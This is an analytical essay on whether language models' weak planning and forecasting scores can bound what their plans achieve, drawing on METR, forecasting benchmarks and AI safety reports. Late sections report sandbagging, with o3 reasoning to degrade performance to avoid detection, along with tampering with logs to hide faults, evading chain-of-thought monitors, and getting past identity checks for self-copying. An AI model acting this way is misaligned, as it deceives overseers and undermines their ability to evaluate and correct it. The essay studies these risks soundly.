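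H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A model with a tenth of the error rate can manage a task about ten times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets a model manage 693 steps instead of 69. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

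Real models do not keep a constant error rate. In the running-total task, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and another wrong answer is more probable after many wrong ones. Larger models were more accurate after a long record of correct answers, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

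Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and they worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting older turns from the record also helped models that do not reason first.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single reply while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps.

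Adding numbers is much simpler than most execution because it involves no choice between actions and no unexpected events. A model that adds well may therefore still execute poorly elsewhere, but one that adds badly will probably have trouble with any long list of steps.

### Were the puzzle failures failures of reasoning?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models only appear to reason, citing their complete failure once a puzzle becomes long enough. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

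Sinha and colleagues think the models had the right procedure for solving the puzzles but made mistakes in carrying it out, and they point out that the models followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. By the formula, even a constant error rate could look like a collapse as the puzzles get longer. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks (127 moves), 36% of the time with 10 disks (1,023 moves), and less than 2% of the time with 12 disks (4,095 moves). The Apple researchers also gave the models the solution procedure, and the models still failed at about the same point, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in execution.

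The same explanation may apply to some older results. Stechly and colleagues concluded that accumulating errors did not cause GPT-4 Turbo's failures in arithmetic, because the model got every operation right when it did each one separately. But the models in the running-total task were also nearly perfect on the first step and still failed within a few turns. Perfect scores on isolated steps therefore do not rule out execution errors in a long task, especially for models prone to self-conditioning.

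Other failures do not fit this explanation. Reasoning models did worse on Sokoban puzzles that needed more than 25 moves. Similar models can carry out hundreds of simple steps, so the problem is more likely to be choosing the moves than carrying them out. o1-preview also failed to notice that a goal contradicted itself, which was not an execution failure because there was no correct plan to carry out.

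The reason a plan fails matters to the ceiling argument. If a model lists the 1,023 moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle and slips at move 600, the plan is invalid even if the model understands the puzzle. But a program that solves the puzzle takes only a few lines, and a computer can run it without a slip. If the model can write that program, its failure to list the moves is weak evidence about what its plans can achieve with a reliable executor.

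### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures planning and execution together. The agents it tests work mostly on software tasks, using tools and seeing the result of each action. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a human expert two hours.

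GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that prediction much too conservative.

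METR's May 2026 report, as summarized in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gave similar figures for the best public models, with a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about an hour and a half at 80%. METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80%.

These estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. When METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited the scoring.

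Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

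The gap between the two horizons implies that some fairly short tasks are hard for these agents for reasons other than length. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of human work, the formula would put its 80% horizon at about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's May report, the 80% horizon is only about an eighth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails about one in five tasks that take a person 90 minutes, whereas the formula predicts one in twelve.

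GPT-5's results support the same conclusion. It could look up and add numbers for 2,176 steps with 80% success, which would take a person about three hours at five seconds per step. Yet its 80% horizon on METR's tasks was only 25 minutes. On software, it was probably held back by trouble deciding what to do, or finding out what it needed to know, rather than by its ability to carry out simple steps.

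### Agents that replan

An agent that observes and replans can achieve more than it could by following any plan it wrote at the start. The theorem on open-loop control implies that a fixed plan cannot contain more information than the planner had when writing it, but an agent keeps learning as it works. For example, suppose a lock has ten wheels, each showing the digits 0 to 9, and clicks whenever a wheel is in the right position. Someone who listens can open it in at most 100 tries. A plan fixed in advance can only list codes to try, and there are ten billion possible codes.

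The listener could have planned beforehand to "turn each wheel until it clicks." This plan works, but it contains none of the code. The listener gets the 33 bits needed to single out the right code from the lock, after the planner has finished. A software engineer's plan to "run the tests, find the fault and fix it" is similar. It contains almost no information, and its success depends on what the executor learns and decides.

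Replanning also lets an agent check its work and repair some of its mistakes, whereas the formula for H treats every mistake as fatal. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would do as well as one with 99.9% accuracy, and its horizon at 50% success would rise from 69 steps to 693. This works only if the agent notices the mistake while it can still undo it.

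Replanning has had mixed results. On ALFWorld, all three models that Oota and colleagues tested scored 4 to 11 percentage points higher when they revised the plan after each step than when they followed a fixed one. On SWE-bench Verified, revising raised one model's score by 2 points and lowered the scores of the other two by 6 and 8 points.

Zambrano and colleagues found that agents that wrote a new plan at every step often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress, or declared part of a task finished too early. They solved a given task less consistently than agents with a fixed plan. But when both kinds of agent wrote their plans as numbered lists, the replanning agents solved at least as many different tasks, and their overall success rate was equal or slightly higher for all three models. Fixed plans did better only with narratives for GPT-4.1 mini, checklists for Qwen2.5-VL, and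 both formats for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kumar and colleagues tested a more limited kind of replanning. When a plan failed, the executor used the record of the attempt to choose the faulty part, the planner rewrote only that part, and the task restarted. They report that this raised success on ALFWorld from about 45% to 60%. The 60% is consistent with the repair rate from a different experiment, in which a judge with a correct plan chose the part to rewrite. At the lower repair rate they report for executors without such a judge, success would be about 52% to 55%. Some of the gain may also come from having a second attempt.

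An agent can benefit from replanning only if it checks the results of its actions, and the agents in the plain-English tests rarely did. Better models may check more reliably. The executor also does not have to be a language model. If a company's staff carry out a model's plan, they will notice when a step fails and find another way to reach the goal, even if the model is no longer involved.

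## Does an unpredictable world limit what a long plan can achieve?

Replanning helps because events seldom go as planned. If the world is unpredictable enough, even a superb planner may gain little by thinking far ahead. In November 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* that real societies are this unpredictable.

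Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass people in many fields, but they doubt that it will have much of an advantage in long-term strategy. They call a goal short-term if other people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a computer program or a scientific paper. A bridge design also counts, although the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's income over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

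### Why foresight might stop paying

Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather. Elaborate computer models easily beat simple rules when forecasting a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Eventually the best model does no better than the average for the season. They think economies and politics behave similarly, because they involve many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another.

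They use "chaotic" loosely, for systems in which small differences at the start lead to large differences later. A standard calculation shows why this is so hard to overcome. Let e be the error in measuring the present, E the error that makes a forecast useless, and d the time in which an error doubles. The forecast then lasts for

T = d × log₂(E / e)

If errors double every two days and the largest tolerable error, E, is a thousand times the initial measurement error, e, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately adds only another 20 days.

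Errors in prediction compound over a long plan just as errors in execution do. If a strategy needs 20 independent predictions to be correct, raising the reliability of each from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 12% to 82%. Better prediction can therefore help long plans more than short ones, as long as it can still reduce some of the uncertainty. Barak and Edelman's argument holds only if no one can reduce most of the uncertainty that remains.

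### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation in terms managers can check, such as "sell this product at a loss to gain market share". The managers make the decision and then look at the results.

An AI chief executive would choose a strategy that has no short justification. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every possible sequence of replies, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. A company would have to follow a strategy like this blindly for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because one unexpected event can make most of the tree irrelevant. They also doubt that a sensible board would agree to such a strategy.

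A limit set by chaos would apply even to a perfect planner, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the competition tasks is no evidence against it. Planning tests suggest a different kind of limit, which applies to one model at one time and may be higher for the next model.

Unpredictability also sets a much higher ceiling. Barak and Edelman compare a long-term AI with people who have short-term AI to help them, and they conclude that the long-term AI would not dominate, but not that its plans would be harmless. People have started world wars with no better foresight than this argument allows, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect people to use AI for warfare and manipulation. The ceiling argument holds only if plans can steer events very little, while Barak and Edelman's argument implies only that an AI's long plans would steer events little more than the plans of well-equipped people.

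### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term decisions. As evidence, they cite figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
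| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

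The figures do not support that much. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, even though running a larger company presumably involves longer horizons and more people. Several readers who replied to the essay also pointed out that leaders need charisma, experience and luck, and that people who excel at everything are very rare. Suppose success depended equally on nine unrelated traits. People three standard deviations above average in overall suitability would then average only one standard deviation above in each trait, which is roughly where Swedish chief executives score. Yet each further gain in a trait would help as much as the last. We would therefore expect modest scores among leaders even if the returns to intelligence never diminished.

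Differences among people are also weak evidence about abilities far outside the human range. One reader estimated that the head of Amazon could read perhaps a thousand pages of other people's summaries in a day. An AI in the same job could take in tens of millions of times as much, including the records of individual customers. The reader argued that if short-term AI systems did that analysis and the human chief executive just approved the results, those systems would be running the company. One of the essay's authors replied that chief executives already have employees more intelligent than themselves without being figureheads.

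### Growth does not need a forecast

One reply accepted the mathematics of chaos but disputed its application. In a system confined to fixed bounds, such as the weather, information about the starting point gradually disappears. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on any timescale that matters here. They have grown for centuries and could keep growing for a long time before reaching a physical limit. A planner who cannot predict which companies will exist in 30 years can still work towards having more money and better technology by then.

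One of the essay's authors answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future and that a fairly simple rule captures them. The rest, the author argued, is mostly noise, and complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones. The critic replied that processes run at many speeds at once and the fast ones influence the slow ones, so a planner can choose a slow process to influence and work backwards to what it has to do this week.

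The argument that simple rules do as well as complicated ones applies better to forecasting than to planning. A simple rule may predict economic growth as well as any complicated one, but causing growth is a different task. Someone who invents a cheaper battery changes the trend and needs to forecast only the battery's performance, which a laboratory can measure. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at this kind of work.

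### Plans that need less prediction

Planners can also make their plans depend less on forecasts. A farmer who can't predict rain can dig a well. The well costs money, but it makes the harvest depend less on the weather, a chaotic system that no amount of intelligence could forecast months ahead.

Keeping options open has a similar effect. Suppose a project will meet ten obstacles, each of which can take one of two equally likely forms. A plan that commits to one response to each obstacle has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. A complete tree of contingencies would have 1,024 branches. But a planner who prepares both responses to each obstacle needs only 20 preparations, and can choose between them when the obstacle appears. This works if the executor can observe which form each obstacle takes. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem describes the advantage that such information gives a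 controller.

The other option is to remove the source of the uncertainty. A company that buys its main competitor no longer has to guess the competitor's next price. The convergent instrumental strategies in Bensinger's argument are useful largely because they protect a plan against events its author did not foresee. Unpredictability therefore weakens elaborate schemes but gives a planner more reason to acquire power. An AI that understood the limits of its forecasts might prefer a crude plan of this kind to a clever one.

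A comment under Barak and Edelman's essay argues that they would have to show that every long strategy fails, because an AI would need only one that works. That asks too much, since they claim only that a decisive advantage is unlikely. But their examples concern intricate strategies, so they provide no evidence against simple ones.

### Can short-term systems be dangerous?

Barak and Edelman favor building AI systems that do only short tasks, which may seem safest if short tasks are where AI's strength lies. They argue that a system trained on short tasks should consistently develop a long-term goal only if the goal is connected to what the training rewards. For example, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write one faulty test, accept a low score now, and get high scores later. They think it would have no reason to do this, because training rewarded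 each task separately, not the total score across tasks.

In a long reply to the essay, a reader described two ways this could go wrong. In the first, a company rewards an AI for code that performs well during its first hours in use. The reward favors good code, but it also favors code that hides its faults, for instance by altering logs or suppressing complaints. Months later the company discovers some of this tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will eventually discover. In the second case, it has to consider what people will find out months later, so the company has accidentally lengthened the AI's horizon. The reader put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at about 40%, as a wild guess.

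The other route starts with an AI that happens to acquire some long-term goal during training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to do every short task well, because poor results would lead the training process to change its goal. Almost any long-term goal gives it this reason, so high scores on short tasks cannot rule such goals out. This directly answers Barak and Edelman's argument by supplying the connection between long-term goals and short-term rewards that they say is missing. The reader called it speculative and gave it a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple fixes do not solve.

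In reply, one of the essay's authors suggested using separate systems to write code, test it and evaluate it, each with its own measurable target, and possibly ending their training before deployment. Another reader doubted that companies would overlook the problem for long, since tampering would eventually hurt their profits. The critic agreed that tampering would be costly, but thought companies might train away only the tampering they could see.

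A third danger is that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning could rely on short plans that use its strengths, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman reply that defenders would have AI too, and could use it to make systems much harder to attack. Their reply depends on the balance between attack and defense and has little to do with chaos.

### How well do models forecast?

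Forecasting tests offer the most direct evidence about whether foresight has a limit near the human level. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The human standard is the *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

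Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams. Like Barak and Edelman, they think much of the error is unavoidable and people are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander quotes their prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and argues that they may be right if AI stops improving after it reaches the level of the best people, but are wrong if it keeps improving.

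AI has roughly matched superforecasters on one major test, ForecastBench. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best language model score improved from 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 to 0.102 a year later, when superforecasters still led by 0.017. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, expected the gap to close around November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

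The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so its comparison has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that only the superforecasters or only the models answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

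Live contests that use newer human forecasts are less favorable to AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared teams of its best professionals with teams of the best AI systems in four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals won all four, and that they still led individual systems in May 2026. If the trend for models with simple prompts continues, they would reach parity in about June 2027. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about 50 questions, people took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

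These results are consistent with diminishing returns, but also with steady improvement that happens to be passing the human level now. Only the trend beyond that level can distinguish the two explanations. Nobody has yet published evidence of a plateau in these tests. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are but notes that nobody yet knows where that limit is.

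### Are the models forecasting or copying?

Some ForecastBench questions come with a current market price, which a model can repeat as its forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared entrants' forecasts with the prices they had received. By August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had beaten it.

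A high score on these questions may therefore be weak evidence of a model's own foresight. But the result gives Barak and Edelman some support. A market price already combines the judgment of many people, and if neither the best AI nor the best human forecasters can clearly improve on it, there may not be much left to predict. The support is limited because an average over all questions can hide a real advantage on a few of them. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market at predicting US Federal Reserve decisions, whereas an AI system that the *Financial Times* tested only matched it.

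### Does the advantage shrink with time?

Barak and Edelman's claim is about how the value of skill changes with the horizon, which few tests report. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports it for questions from prediction markets. Both the models' and the markets' forecasts improved as the outcome approached. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market was more accurate in the final hours because its prices reflected news sooner.

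Within the range tested, the models did better against the market at longer horizons. This goes against the simple claim that the advantage of analysis falls steadily with time. It may still fit Barak and Edelman's version, which expects skill to matter most at intermediate horizons, because these questions may not extend beyond them. Early prices may also be poor because few people have started trading, which would make the market easier to beat.

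There is very little evidence about longer periods. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040. Alexander doubts that forecasters' records on next year's elections tell us much about strange events or changes that take decades, which a plan to transform the world would have to deal with.

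### Many short forecasts

An AI may not need to predict that far ahead. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the founder of an AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes the founder, though the most successful traders are the most likely to talk about their results.

A small advantage could produce such a gain if the system used it often enough. Suppose a forecaster makes even-money bets, wins 55% of them, and stakes a tenth of its money each time. Its money typically grows by a factor of

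1.1^0.55 × 0.9^0.45 ≈ 1.005

per bet. It would take about 2,200 bets to turn $35 into $2 million, or roughly ten a day for seven months. No forecast has to reach beyond the end of its own bet, and the forecaster can adjust after each result.

This shows why planning can keep yielding returns even if long-range prediction has diminishing returns. The long-term plan is just to keep making good short-term bets, and nearly all the decisions are made along the way. The founder did not expect to repeat the feat, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived. The system's growth slowed because the market was small and contested, not because of chaos, and a larger market would raise that limit.

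## Can a planning score serve as an upper limit on what plans can do?

Chaos would limit every planner, but the ceiling argument is based on language models' low test scores. It ends by inferring from a model's low score that the model's plans cannot achieve much. Several people have made this inference publicly, and it can be wrong even when the scores are accurate.

### People who infer safety from weak planning

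Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as a threat to humanity's existence was "complete B.S.", according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. He argued that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and a grasp of the physical world, all of which even a house cat has.

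LeCun doesn't expect AI to stay that way. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that can plan their actions and are "controllable and safe by design", whereas language models' safety comes from fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through other architectures. It also reports that he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering keeps low.

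LeCun therefore argues that present models are harmless because they can't plan, which is the ceiling argument, and that later ones will be harmless because engineers will build in guardrails along with the planning. But language models might learn to plan before anyone builds the safer architecture, and neither argument covers that case. Gemini 3.1 Pro may already be an example, since it solved more competition tasks than the best classical planner. LeCun could reply that he means planning in the physical world, which PDDL tasks don't test.

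The most explicit version of the inference comes from Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a blog post from the GPT-4 era. Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, reasons roughly as follows:

1. To cause harm, an AI has to devise a plan for reaching a harmful goal.
2. The plan has subgoals, and the AI has to know that it has achieved one before it moves to the next.
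3. To know this, it has to tell what is true now that was not true before.
4. Language models cannot tell what is true, so they cannot cause harm.

Saba writes about an AI that decides on a harmful goal and pursues it. He sets aside harm people do by misusing a tool, and he grants that people could be harmed by trusting everything a model tells them.

The second step is not true of all plans. The 1,638-action plan for ten blocks in an unknown arrangement reaches its goal without anyone checking anything on the way. When a plan does need checking, the planner doesn't have to do it. A person following a model's instructions can see whether a step worked, and a model with tools can run a command and read the result. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested seldom looked at the current state, which supports Saba's point about how some models behave. But those agents had a tool for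 looking, and training might change how often they use it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reason more carefully in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review drawing on more than 100 experts. They discuss "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. For this to happen, a system would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The abilities include making and carrying out plans despite obstacles, as well as deception, evading oversight, and copying itself to other computers.

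In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough. Agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The reasoning is sound, because an outcome that requires several abilities cannot happen if one of them is missing. They also rely on tests of agents at work rather than on puzzles, and they treat the limit as temporary, noting that models had shown more advanced planning since the first edition of January 2025 and that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

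Their conclusion is narrower than the ceiling argument's, though, because it concerns only an AI that acts for itself over a long period. They separately discuss people who use AI to attack computers or develop weapons. An agent's tendency to lose track of its progress does little to reduce that risk, since the person can keep track.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Let p(u) be the chance that a model solves a task under a setup u, meaning a particular prompt, set of tools, reasoning budget and number of attempts. For safety, the quantity that matters is the best result that anyone could get from the model:

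A = max p(u), over every setup u that someone might use

A test uses one setup, u₀, and estimates p(u₀), which cannot exceed A. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. If VAL accepts a 200-action plan, the model can write that plan, but a rejection shows only that the model didn't write a valid plan on that attempt, from that prompt.

Even as a lower bound, a planning score is reliable only if the model's successes are genuine. A model can score too high by luck on a small test, or by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

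A planning score can understate a model's ability. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of the 45 Spanner tasks with their ordinary names and 41 when random strings replaced the names. The renamed tasks give the model less information, and a simple program can do the renaming, so the model could easily have solved at least ten more tasks than the first score showed.

The setup around a model can matter much more than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out what to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores under two versions of the test setup at each level of reasoning effort. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the highest level, and 17.5% and 98.0% at the low level. Someone who saw only the 17.5% might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was poor at such games. The setup with the higher score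 was also cheaper to run.

### What would make it an upper bound?

A low score puts an upper limit on a model's ability only if the testers came close to the best setup. That first requires a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Much of the recent work on this is about hacking and comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each doubling of the budget brought about the same further gain, and the researchers saw no plateau. When performance is still rising like this, a score depends partly on how much computing the testers chose to pay for.

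In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute deliberately limits each model to 2.5 million tokens on a set of short hacking tasks, which keeps scores low enough to compare models over time. The institute says that this cap, together with a simple agent program, understates what the models can do. On its larger simulations it allows up to 100 million tokens, more than five further doublings, and it expects that performance would keep improving beyond that.

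GPT-5.5's results show how much can depend on the cap. The model solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the cap. Like most planning scores, the capped score is useful for measuring progress but was never meant as an upper limit.

To give an upper limit, a test must also let models use tools. Corrêa and colleagues disabled tools and kept the models' default settings, so they tested whether a model can plan unaided but not what it can do with a classical planner.

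The number of attempts also matters, even if nothing else changes. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten independent attempts about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, ten failures would be the normal result, yet someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A record of no successes therefore sets a limit only for people who will try about as often as the testers did.

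A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 was given questions about dangerous subjects, along with information that a high score might lead its developers to remove the ability being tested. Its written reasoning included the possibility that it should "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection."

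These situations were artificial, and they do not show that any model has hidden its planning ability in an ordinary benchmark. But sandbagging is a particular problem for treating a planning score as an upper limit. If a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid restrictions, it has made a small plan to accept a worse result now for more freedom later, and its low score comes from the same ability that the score seems to rule out.

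Testers noticed o3's reasoning because the model wrote it down. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this kind of oversight is weakening. Models increasingly reason without writing it down, so a written plan may not show all the planning behind it. Bengio and colleagues report that methods for reducing such behavior work only partly, and that penalizing it during training can teach a model to evade the monitor.

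Further training can also draw out ability. It greatly raised Qwen3-32B's score on TravelPlanner, though partly by teaching the model the test's rules rather than revealing ability it already had. This distinction matters less for safety, because anyone with the hardware can further train a model whose weights are public. An upper bound on what people can do with such a model has to include what it can do after more training.

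An upper bound also goes out of date as models improve. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate continued, a tenfold safety margin would last about 16 months. The institute doesn't offer the trend as a forecast, but the next two models it tested were well above it. A limit can fail even without a new release, because developers keep training the same model. A later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came within weeks of an early one, completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

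### From the test to the dangerous plan

If a model still failed after testers met all these conditions, the testers would have an upper bound on its ability to do the tasks in the test. To extend that bound to dangerous plans, they would need to show that those plans require the same ability.

A simple inequality makes this possible in some cases. A plan cannot succeed more often than any step that it cannot do without:

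P(plan succeeds) ≤ P(necessary step succeeds)

Bengio and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems that might copy themselves to new computers. Renting cloud computers can require passing an identity check, which models could not do reliably. If a model passes the check 5% of the time, a plan that depends on it cannot succeed more than 5% of the time, however good the rest of the plan is.

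The bound holds only if the step is necessary. A model might get around the identity check with a stolen account or a paid accomplice. Puzzle planning is even easier to get around, because a model that cannot put actions in order can hand that job to a planner such as Fast Downward or leave it to the person who will carry out the plan. Many harmful plans also have only a few steps, in an obvious order.

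A planning score is also harder to use as an upper limit because language models' abilities don't follow a single scale of difficulty, where failing an easy task means failing every harder one. People's abilities fit such a scale somewhat better. The AI Security Institute notes that language models struggle with some tasks people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. A model that can't stack five blocks might therefore still be able to do something ambitious.

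### Errors in both directions

Puzzle scores understate what a plan can do when it depends more on knowledge than on search. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That same year GPT-5, with search tools and no special training, passed about a fifth of the requests in TravelPlanner. The biological tests did not show that the models would give such help, but a company that judged its model only by its travel plans would have seen no reason to run them.

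The worry in that case is about what the model knows. A novice who asks for help may need a fact that is hard to find, or an explanation of why an experiment keeps failing. The novice can work out much of the order of the steps alone, or ask again after each one. This exchange is unlike a test in which the model is given all the possible actions and must put them in the right order.

For other plans, puzzles overstate competence. In Blocksworld the rules are complete, nobody moves the blocks back, and a failed attempt does no harm. Real plans depend on rules that nobody states, and GPT-5.6 did far worse on the unstated needs in the TREK travel test than on the stated ones. Real plans also depend on how other people respond, which classical planning leaves out. If a company cuts its prices to gain customers, its competitor may do the same a day later. Reliability also matters more when mistakes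 do serious damage. A planner that succeeds one time in five needs about five attempts on average if it can keep trying, but a general who loses the first battle may not have enough soldiers left to fight another.

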